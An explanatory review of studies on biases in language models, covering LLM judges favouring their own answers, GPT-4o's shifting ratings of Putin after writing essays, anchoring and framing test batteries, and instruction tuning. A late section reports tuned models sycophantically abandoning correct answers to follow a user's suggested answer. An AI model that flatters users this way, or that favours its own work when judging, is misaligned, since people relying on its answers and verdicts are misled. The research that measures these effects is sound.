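Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, dealt with the first problem by using questions whose answers a program can check: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), the MMLU knowledge test and a set of programming tasks. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The judge saw every pair in both orders and could vote for either answer or declare a tie. If it chose different answers in the two orders, the result counted as a tie, so a judge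 that always picked the first answer would show no self-preference.

More accurate models voted for their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82), and they were usually right to do so. Chen and colleagues looked at the mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer on these, it was right 97% of the time.

But that percentage would be high even for a strong model that always voted for itself. Suppose a judge and its rival disagree on 100 questions, and the judge is right on 95 of them:

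| | Perfect judge | Judge that always votes for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for itself when right (95 questions) | 95 | 95 |
| Votes for itself when wrong (5 questions) | 0 | 5 |
| Share of its self-votes that are correct | 100% | 95% |
| Share of its wrong answers that it votes for | 0% | 100% |

Only the last row clearly separates the two judges. Qwen2.5-72B did badly on this measure. When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU. On both tests, more accurate models tended to choose their own wrong answers at higher rates in such cases, although they made fewer mistakes overall.

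The 86% also depends on how the cases are weighted. Chen and colleagues gave every rival the same weight, even though weak rivals seldom beat the judge. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, Qwen2.5-72B's rate in mathematics was 99.6% against Mistral 7B but 21% against Mistral Small. Giving the six available rivals equal weight in their results yields 65%, compared with their overall figure of 54%. The rest of the difference from 86% may come from scoring, because Chen and colleagues counted verdicts and Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities.

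### A comparison with other models' mistakes

A perfect judge would never vote for a wrong answer, so a rate of 54% looks like a large bias. A judge that was guessing, however, would vote for the wrong answer half of the time, whoever had written it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured how each judge treats the mistakes of other models:

1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference answer.
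2. Find another model that also got this question wrong. Put its answer in place of the judge's own and record the probability again. If several models qualify, use their average.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. For tasks without a right answer, such as translation, an answer counted as wrong if other language models, acting as neutral judges, preferred the reference answer.

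These are some of the results:

| Judge and test | Votes for its own wrong answers | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

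Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers about as often. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B did favour their own answers, though by much less than their raw rates suggest.

The last row comes from a repeat of the 2024 experiment on news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each judged summaries from two collections. In all four cases, they voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. This test therefore did not support the finding that started the debate.

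### How half of the results can survive when 90% of the effect does not

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and report that 51% of the results remained statistically significant (28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset in their main table). They also report that the comparison explains away an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. Their introduction and conclusion make this meaning clear, but their abstract could be read to mean that the significant results contain 89.6% of all the self-preference.

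The two figures are compatible because a small effect can be significant if there are many consistent observations. In translation, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 42.4% to 3.1 points, and the remainder was clearly significant because it came from 690 cases. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's remaining self-preference was three times as large, at 9.4 points, but with only 29 cases it just missed significance (p = 0.051).

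The average of 89.6% also mixes two groups. It covers the 50 combinations other than the news summaries:

| Result after the comparison | Combinations | Average share explained away |
|---|---|---|
| Significant self-preference | 28 | 75% |
| No significant self-preference | 22 | 108% |
| All | 50 | 90% |

A share above 100% means the judge voted for other models' mistakes more often than for its own. These cases pull the average up, so "10% remains" describes neither group well. Where self-preference was significant, about a quarter of the original figure remained on average, and the remainder ranged from 1 to 23 points. If no judge had any self-preference, a 5% threshold would produce about three significant results out of 54, so the 28 found are far too many to attribute to chance.

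### Are the matched answers equally good?

The comparison assumes that the two wrong answers are equally bad, but the researchers matched them only on being worse than the reference. One wrong solution can contain a small slip while another makes no sense. This matters most for the news summaries, where the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. These replacements may have been better than GPT-4's summaries and still worse than the reference, in which case GPT-4 was right to give them more votes. That difference in quality could mask a real self-preference.

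Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Results were similar, though more uncertain, when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge. Results were also similar when they used only models of comparable overall accuracy, and leaving out models from the judge's own family made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that bad matches explain the whole reduction, but they are not conclusive for subjective tasks, where language models also decided which answer was worse.

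They also measured how uncertain the judges were, using entropy, which is highest when the probability of a vote is 50% and lowest when it is 0% or 100%. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were similarly uncertain about those of other models (a correlation of 0.85). This fits the idea that hard questions cause the bad votes, but it is weak evidence against self-preference because entropy doesn't show which way a judge leans. A judge that votes for its own answer with 70% probability and for another model's with 30% has the same entropy in both cases.

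The comparison also casts doubt on longer reasoning as a proposed remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out more reasoning before the verdict. Using the comparison, Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning may have helped judges spot mistakes in general, which would lower the rate at which they voted for their own wrong answers without changing how they treat their own answers relative to others'.

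### Letting both authors judge

If both authors judge both wrong answers, researchers can separate how convincing an answer is from whether its author favours it. Suppose models X and Y have each answered the same questions wrongly, and each compares both wrong answers with a correct one. The table gives the share of votes for the wrong answer:

| | X's wrong answers | Y's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
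| X as judge | 50% | 40% |
| Y as judge | 45% | 35% |

X and Y both vote for X's answers 10 points more often than for Y's, so X's mistakes are more convincing. With X as the only judge, this would count as self-preference. Averaged over both judges, the preference for one's own answers is (10 − 10)/2, or zero. If Y instead voted for its own answers 10 points more often, the average would be +10 points, and the quality of the answers could not explain it.

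Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used this kind of design with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had the models choose story elements instead of writing. Each model made 30 selections, each time picking the 20 most useful items for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. All ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

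Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 4.88 against 3.79, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections clearly lower than the rest.

Chae and colleagues then estimated self-preference while adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points. It was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same one or two scores.

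Leaving out two judges could look like a convenient choice, so they also ran an analysis with all ten in which each judge could have its own degree of self-preference. The average was again not significant, but the judges differed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points across the scores. The result therefore does not show that every judge is impartial, because an average near zero can combine judges that favour their own work with judges that mark it down.

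The task also excludes one possible source of self-preference. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that judges favour text they find predictable, which their own writing usually is. A list of ready-made sentences doesn't carry a model's own writing style. Even so, a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Other studies still find that judges favour written answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites two such studies, one that adjusted for answer quality and one in which judges graded against a list of criteria.

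### When the judge is told who wrote the answer

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges whose selection they were rating, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own selections and another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally in the first experiment. The judge rated each selection three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with the label "another language model".

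Judges gave selections labelled as their own an average of 4.92 or 4.91 points, depending on who had really made them, and those labelled as another model's 4.50 or 4.48. The label therefore changed the average rating by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label.

Naming a model in the label would also have made self-preference harder to measure. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude appear biased towards itself and Gemini biased against itself, although the names' reputations alone could explain both patterns.

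An experiment with models' names also suggests that labels matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes how GPT, Gemini and Claude tended to match pleasant words with their own name and unpleasant words with a competitor's. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the models through an API, without any text identifying them, and returned when the researchers added that text. When they told a model that it was a different one, it favoured the name they had given it.

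Together, these experiments establish that the raw share of votes a judge gives itself does not measure bias. They also show that judges can react strongly to being told that something is their own. We still don't know how much current models favour their own written answers when they aren't told who wrote them. A test would need pairs of current models that have made mistakes on the same questions. Each model would judge both answers, and people would check that the mistakes are about equally convincing. Running the test once without labels and once with true and false labels would separate a model's recognition of its own text from its reaction to the label.

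### The essays about Putin

The cognitive dissonance experiment also tests whether a model treats something differently because it is the model's own. In the human version, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose and then report their attitude, which tends to move towards the essay's position. According to the theory, the shift should be larger when people believe they chose freely to write the essay, because they then have to reconcile that choice with their beliefs and can't blame an order.

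Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on an unrelated subject, the normal distribution. It then rated Putin on four seven-point questions, including his overall leadership and his effect on Russia. The researchers told the model that the rating was an unrelated task and that it should give its true view and not rely on the essay.

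The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. Lehr and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Compared with the unrelated essay, a favourable essay raised the rating by 2.16 standard deviations and a critical one lowered it by 1.80.

For the second study, they collected 900 responses and varied whether the model had a choice. In one version, the prompt demanded a particular essay. In the other, it told the model that it was free to choose, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. These are the average ratings on a standardised scale, where 0 is the overall average:

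| Essay | No choice | Choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | +0.40 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 | +0.11 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.17 |

Measured against the unrelated essay about statistics (middle row), choice had a similar effect on the favourable and unfavourable essays. It added about 0.29 to the shift in favour of Putin and 0.27 to the shift against him, and both increases were significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.005). The raw ratings make the effect look much larger for the favourable essays because offering a choice also raised ratings slightly when the essay was about statistics.

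However, about three quarters of the effect appeared even when the model had no choice and was following an order. The gap between favourable and critical essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one.

Lehr and colleagues also considered whether the model had written better essays when it could choose, and had then been persuaded by them. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Taking these ratings into account barely changed the effect of choice. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that the researchers also confirmed the result with essays about the presidents of China and Egypt.

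### Are the effects larger than in people?

The researchers describe these effects as much larger than those in experiments on people. With a choice, ratings after the favourable and critical essays differed by 4.18 standard deviations. But this measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between average ratings by how much ratings vary within each group. A group of people includes some who admire Putin and many who don't, while repeated answers from one model usually vary much less.

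The same 1.5-point shift in the average rating on a seven-point scale gives a d of 1 if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, as it might be among people, but 3.75 if it is 0.4 points, as it might be among repeated answers from a model. The Harvard Gazette gives some of the results in points. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing to write a critical one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. Those are large shifts for a short essay, but we would need people's ratings on the same scale to tell how much larger they are than the human effect.

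### Context or dissonance

A language model's next words depend on the text so far, so a favourable essay in the conversation should make favourable ratings more likely. Lehr and colleagues raised this explanation and accepted that it might explain part of the shift. But they argued that it could not explain the effect of choice, since a machine should not react differently depending on whether it was told to write the essay or given a choice. They concluded that GPT-4o shows something that functions like a human sense of self, without claiming that the model is conscious.

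Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject that argument. The words that offer the model a choice are part of the prompt, so its reaction to them is also an effect of context. Small and seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can have large effects, so a model can respond differently to two prompts without having a self.

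They also repeated the first study three times, but with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay no matter who had written it. This held in the ordinary chat interface, through the API, and when the entire exchange appeared in a single message with labels for who had written each part.

This experiment shows that the basic shift does not require the model to write anything. A person who only reads someone else's essay may be persuaded by it, but has done nothing that conflicts with their own views, so there is no dissonance to resolve. However, the main evidence for dissonance was the effect of choice, which the experiment did not vary, so the critics have an argument about that effect but no data.

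Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they denied treating it as a person. They also presented new data that they believe invalidate the critics' evidence. If those data show that a model's own essay changes its ratings more than a supplied one does, they would again support a role for authorship. But the data would not show why choice matters unless the experiment also varied choice.

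Choice could affect a model's ratings without any dissonance. People who choose to write in favour of a politician are more likely to admire the politician than people who are told to. Suppose half of all writers admire Putin, and 70% of the admirers and 30% of the others would choose to write the favourable essay. Then 70% of those who chose it are admirers, compared with 50% of those who were told to write it. If a model continues the text as its likely writer would, it should therefore rate Putin higher after a free choice. Lehr and colleagues mention a similar theory about people, that we infer our attitudes from our own behaviour.

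The two prompts also differed in more than whether they gave the model a choice. One was a demand, and the other was a friendly request that mentioned both kinds of essay and explained what would help the researchers. Either the friendlier tone or the explanation could have brought the model's later answers more in line with the request.

### The human effect in 39 laboratories

The comparison with people also has a problem, because a large replication of the human experiment did not find the effect of choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes the replication, which involved nearly 4,900 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the laboratories, students wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which most students opposed. Some had to write it, some were given the option,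 and a control group wrote about a neutral topic instead.

Students who wrote in favour of higher fees moved towards that position more than the control group did. But those given a choice about writing the essay moved no more than those who had to write it. This shows that the effect of choice is much less dependable in people than the theory suggests. It does not prove that choice never matters, because the project used an adapted version of a 1983 experiment about a campus alcohol ban.

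GPT-4o's ratings and the attitudes of the students in the largest human test both moved in the direction of the essays they wrote. But only GPT-4o's shift grew when the writer had a choice, as the classic theory of dissonance predicts. GPT-4o may have learned this pattern from the many textbooks and articles that describe the classic effect, but neither experiment tests this.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

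An essay in the conversation shifts GPT-4o's ratings even if the model did not write it. It is still unclear whether choice matters because the model made the choice or because the text mentions one. To find out, researchers would have to vary both choice and authorship in the same experiment. In half of the conversations, the model would write the essay, either by choice or on demand. In the other half, it would read an equally good essay and be told that another writer had written it by choice or on demand.

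In the second study by Lehr and colleagues, giving the model a choice widened the gap between favourable and critical essays by 0.56. If another writer's choice widened it by the same amount, the model's own choice would add nothing, and dissonance would not be needed to explain the result. If another writer's choice had no effect, the result would depend on the model's own role in the conversation. That would support the claim of a humanlike pattern, although a model could still produce the pattern by imitating how people describe themselves after making a choice.

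Each version would need several wordings, including a polite order and a blunt offer of a choice, to separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of tone. A group of people would also have to do the same task with the same rating scale. Otherwise, researchers would again be comparing the model with what a theory predicts about people.

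## What large test batteries find when direction is counted

A test battery scores many biases with one rule, so that rule affects every result. An unsigned score measures how much a model's answers change when the experimenter adds something irrelevant, such as a high number. A signed score also shows whether they change in the same direction as people's answers. Large batteries have found bias in nearly every model, but in an October 2026 study that used signed scores, anchoring was the only one of six biases that, on average, shifted answers in the same direction as people's.

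### What an unsigned score counts

Suppose a battery has ten anchoring questions, each with 11 options. A high number moves the model's answer up by two options on five questions and down by two on the other five. The signed score averages zero because the shifts cancel, while the unsigned score averages 0.2, since each shift covers two of the ten steps between the first and last options. The model is sensitive to a number that should not matter, but it does not have the human bias, which would have moved most answers up.

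Random error also raises an unsigned score. If a model's answers to a question have a standard deviation of one option, and the experimenter averages ten answers for each version, the two averages will differ by about 0.36 options by chance. A model with no bias would therefore get an unsigned score of about 0.036 on this scale, while its signed score would average zero.

### Three batteries

Knipper and colleagues measured the share of answers that matched a bias. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases, filled in the specifics of each in 25 ways, and presented every version at five levels of detail. This gave 27,500 prompts per model at each temperature. The score depends heavily on which answers count as biased, because it does not compare an answer with the answer to a neutral version of the same question.

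In one example, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as framing bias, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. A model that guessed at random would count as biased half the time. Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer to 74% of the framing questions and Phi-4 to 18%. Phi-3.5-mini's rate is well above chance, but poor arithmetic could also have contributed to it.

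Some of the answers counted as biased are defensible. In another example, one of two people is a therapist and the other is an electrician. One wears overalls and the other wears dress clothes, and the model has to identify the therapist. Choosing the person in dress clothes counts as bias. But if 80% of electricians and 10% of therapists wore overalls, and the rest wore dress clothes, that choice would be right 97% of the time.

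The CogBias benchmark by Huang and colleagues pairs each question with a control. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four groups of biases. In the judgment group, which includes anchoring, the biasing element lowered the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a judgment as biased if the answer shifted by more than 10 points, and 19.8% of the judgments met that threshold. Neither figure shows whether the shifts were humanlike, because people's answers should rise in some of these tests and fall in others, and the measure of the shift doesn't account for which direction is human. The highest bias rates came from tests of option order.

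A control experiment also weakens the study's evidence that biases have a location in the model. Changing the models' internal activity in random directions reduced biased answers too, and directions learned from biased prompts did only 1.6% better. Directions learned for one group of biases also worked about as well on the other groups.

Bini and colleagues gave twelve models 16 published questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. The table counts the questions on which more than half of a model's answers were humanlike or rational:

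| Model | Mostly humanlike preferences (of 6) | Mostly rational beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models were less humanlike in their preferences and less rational in their beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly humanlike answers to one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings made models' preferences more humanlike, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more rational.

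Memorization could also explain this pattern, since textbooks give the correct answers to the belief questions but mainly report what most people choose on the preference questions. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the pattern also appeared in two newer tasks with charts, which the researchers gave to the models that could read them. When forecasting a random series, the larger models judged its persistence more accurately than the smaller ones. When investing in stocks, they followed the shape of the price chart more closely, as people do.

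### Six biases with a sign

Kraishan scored every shift by its direction. The 30 items covered anchoring, framing, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), escalation of commitment (continuing a failing project because of past investment), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for an existing belief) and availability (judging events as likelier because they come to mind easily). Positive scores run in the human direction:

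| Bias | Average signed score | Models with a positive average | p-value, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | 7 of 7 | 0.037 |
| Availability | −0.04 | 1 of 7 | 0.256 |
| Escalation | −0.07 | 0 of 7 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | 0 of 7 | 0.227 |
| Framing | −0.34 | 0 of 7 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | 0 of 7 | 0.256 |

The OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models had negative signed scores on average, so on the whole they moved away from the human answers. Their unsigned scores averaged between 0.24 and 0.30, far more than random error would normally produce, and a researcher who reported only those scores would describe the models as strongly biased.

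Only the framing reversal is statistically reliable. Kraishan argues that chance in the choice of items would not give four biases the same negative sign in all seven models. But every model answered the same five items per bias, so the models are not independent evidence about the bias. An item would shift all seven models' scores in the same direction if its wording lowered answers for an unrelated reason, or if the benchmark had the human direction wrong. The large negative score for loss aversion could also come from models simply choosing the higher average payoff.

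The study's main question was whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the clearest test because its reasoning ranged from none to an average of about 620 tokens. Its unsigned score stayed flat across that range. Across the four model families, reasoning models scored 0.03 higher than comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.16). Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the effect (p = 0.057).

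### Errors that people do not make

A model can get a negative score without reacting to the biasing element at all. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the decoy effect in *Instructed to Bias*. One phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a third phone that costs $438 and also has a rating of 60 should change nothing, since it is worse than the second, but it makes people more likely to choose the second. The score is the second phone's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it.

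The original GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17 on two versions of this test. It almost always chose the last option. The researchers used every order of the options, so the second phone came last in half of the two-phone lists and a third of the three-phone lists. A model that always picks the last option therefore scores 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. Random guessing gives the same score, so the chance level on this scale is below zero.

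Flan-T5, a Google model, scored −0.18 in one version for another reason. It already chose the more expensive product nearly every time without the decoy, so that product's share could hardly rise. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose it, although it offered nothing extra for the higher price. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi likewise found that models from 2023 made errors unlike the typical human one more often than they made humanlike errors.

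### Anchoring on new questions

Anchoring is the best candidate for a real humanlike bias in these batteries, and several studies have examined it more closely. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used 100 new questions that DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people selected and checked. For 60 questions, the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, then makes its own estimate. The other 40 begin with an irrelevant statement, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then ask for something like the weight of a pelican.

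For the "higher or lower" questions, they collected 100 answers with a high number and 100 with a low one, then calculated

index = |median after high number − median after low number| / |high number − low number|

Suppose the question is how many fjords Norway has, and the two numbers are 500 and 2,500. If the median answer is 1,000 after the low number and 1,800 after the high one, the index is 800/2,000, or 0.4. Studies of people usually find 0.4 to 0.6. But the index uses the absolute value of the difference, so a model that answers 1,800 after the low number and 1,000 after the high one also scores 0.4.

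The researchers counted such a question as anchored if the difference was significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For the irrelevant numbers, they required a significant change averaging more than 20% in size. These are some of the results for the 11 models:

| Model | Anchored, "higher or lower" | Anchored, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% |
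| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 33% | 5% |

The irrelevant-number score does not check direction either. If a model lowered its estimate of the pelican's weight after reading "114", the change would still count. Qwen3's 5% is two questions out of 40, and a 5% significance threshold could produce that many by chance.

### Reading the whole distribution

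The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can show how it reached an estimate, not just the estimate itself. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the probabilities that six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. The questions followed Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, in which people saw a number on a wheel of fortune, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower, and then estimated that percentage. People's median estimate was 25% after seeing the number 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

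The models answered similar questions about other groups of countries. Their expected answers were usually higher after the number 65 than after 10, with a typical difference of 7.2 percentage points. Answers mostly shifted in the same direction with other pairs of numbers, such as 20 and 75, although Llama 2's sometimes moved the opposite way.

A 7-point shift can arise in different ways. People may adjust their estimate away from the anchor but stop too early. A model could produce the same average shift by giving an extra 13% probability to repeating the anchor and otherwise ignoring it, since 13% of the 55-point gap between 10 and 65 is 7.2 points. Copying would appear as a spike in answers at the anchor.

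Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much including the number in the prompt changed the log-probability of each answer, averaged over all 101 answers. This measure does not track the bias. If the number 65 doubled the probability of every percentage, the measure would rise, but the answers' relative probabilities and the expected estimate would stay the same. GPT-Neo's estimates mostly rose with the number, but its overall "anchoring sensitivity" score was negative because this measure often fell.

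Huang, Bie and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind anchoring inside Llama 3.1 8B. They disrupted the input, then restored the model's internal activity for one token and one layer at a time to see which restorations brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question. This shows where the model takes in the number but doesn't explain why the number moves the estimate. The test also used only ten questions, chosen because the model had shown anchoring on them.

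### When the anchor is information

The number in a question such as "Is it higher or lower than 2,500?" may be a hint that 2,500 is a plausible answer, and someone who is unsure can reasonably use it. Suppose a person's own estimate is 1,000 fjords, with a standard deviation of 500, and they treat the number in the question as another person's guess, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The best combination of the two gives the hint a weight of 500²/(500² + 1,000²), or 20%. The person's estimate becomes 1,300 if the question uses 2,500 and 900 if it uses 500, so the anchoring index is 0.2 without any error in reasoning.

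An index of 0.5 would be reasonable only if the hint were as reliable as the person's own estimate. A number from a roulette wheel should get no weight. The results above fit the idea that stronger models partly make this distinction, since GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reacted to irrelevant numbers much less often than to "higher or lower" questions. The comparison is indirect, because the two sets used different questions and thresholds. A direct test would keep the question and the number the same and vary only whether the model is told that the number came from an expert or from a random draw.

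The same doubt applies to the anchoring result in the signed battery. An item from the benchmark that Kraishan used contains the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" followed by a request for an allocation. A manager might read the question as a hint about what others expect. The models' answers shift in the same direction as people's, but part of the shift could be a sensible response to the question.

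### Famous items and learned answers

Valencia-Clavijo left the original United Nations question out of the main results because the models might have seen it in training. The Linda problem poses the same risk, since textbooks have explained for decades that Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A model that has learned this explanation could always get Linda right but still make the same error on 20% of unfamiliar questions. A battery with only the famous version would not detect this bias.

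Questions without a published solution can reveal such errors, as the election questions did with GPT-5, but they do not always. Two current models followed the conjunction rule on average when they rated Jhang's new character sketches one statement at a time.

A model can also appear biased because it has memorized the typical wrong answer, which published accounts repeat along with the right one. When Binz and Schulz changed the bat-and-ball puzzle so that the familiar answer no longer made sense, GPT-3 still gave it.

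A model may still recognise a famous problem when only the names are changed. A stronger check is to change the problem so that the published answer becomes wrong. In the Linda problem, for example, if the second statement says that Linda is a bank teller *or* a feminist, it is at least as likely as the statement that she is a bank teller. A model that still chooses "bank teller" as more likely is repeating the answer to the original problem.

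### Model size and instruction tuning

Bias does not consistently rise or fall with model size. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, but Bini and colleagues found this only for questions about beliefs. In *Instructed to Bias*, the larger of two Flan-T5 models scored higher on three measures of bias and lower on two. One of the lower scores was misleading because it measured the difference between how often the model accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions and how often it accepted them in a neutral version. The larger model accepted more invalid arguments in both versions, but the increase was greater in the neutral one, so the difference shrank.

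That study is best known for finding that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened humanlike biases. It compared base and tuned models on the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias. In the certainty effect, people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In belief bias, people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. The test for belief bias compares arguments about real objects with arguments about invented ones, such as "zints".

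A later study, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, added a model called OLMo, which did not follow the pattern. The table gives signed scores before and after tuning:

| Base model and tuned version | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
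| Mistral 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| OLMo 7B, tuned OLMo | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 |

A base model may score near zero only because it could not do the task. A model that guesses whether an argument is valid will guess equally often with real and invented objects. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the arguments and the bias score rose together. The 2024 study also used adjusted probabilities to determine the base models' answers but took the tuned models' answers from their text, although a small trial of the adjusted probabilities on tuned models gave similar results. When the researchers showed the base Mistral model examples of the answer format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low.

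To test where the biases come from, the researchers in the 2025 study trained OLMo and T5 on both models' instruction data, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar bias patterns than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, and random grouping scored 0.01. Grouping by base model also scored higher than grouping by instruction data for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by others.

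The base model therefore matters more than the instruction data, but a score of 0.10 means the groups overlap heavily. Scores for individual biases also varied between seeds, from near zero in some runs to much higher in others. The results are compatible with those of 2024. Tuning can change a bias score greatly, and the direction of the change depends partly on the base model.

Newer comparisons have mainly tested whether models follow misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and tuned models from five families the same prompts and read their answers the same way. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested answer with it. Llama 3.1 8B did this 11 times before tuning and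 about 5,950 times after. Three other base models also rarely switched, but the base version of Qwen2.5 switched more often than its tuned version.

These are counts rather than rates. A low count shows resistance only if the base model can answer the questions, because a model that answered A to everything would never switch. Evidence from inside the model suggests a smaller change. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that carry a user's opinion already existed in the base model. Tuning increased their effects by roughly a third but hardly changed the parts that retrieve the answer.

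*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that tuning had almost no effect on another bias, optimism about research proposals. It asked base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to judge proposals that experts had already rated. The base model recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and 92.5% of the strong ones, and the tuned model recognised 19.2% and 92.8%, so both look far too optimistic. Qwen may be a special case, since its developers used tuned models to filter the base Qwen2.5 model's training data and to write some of it.

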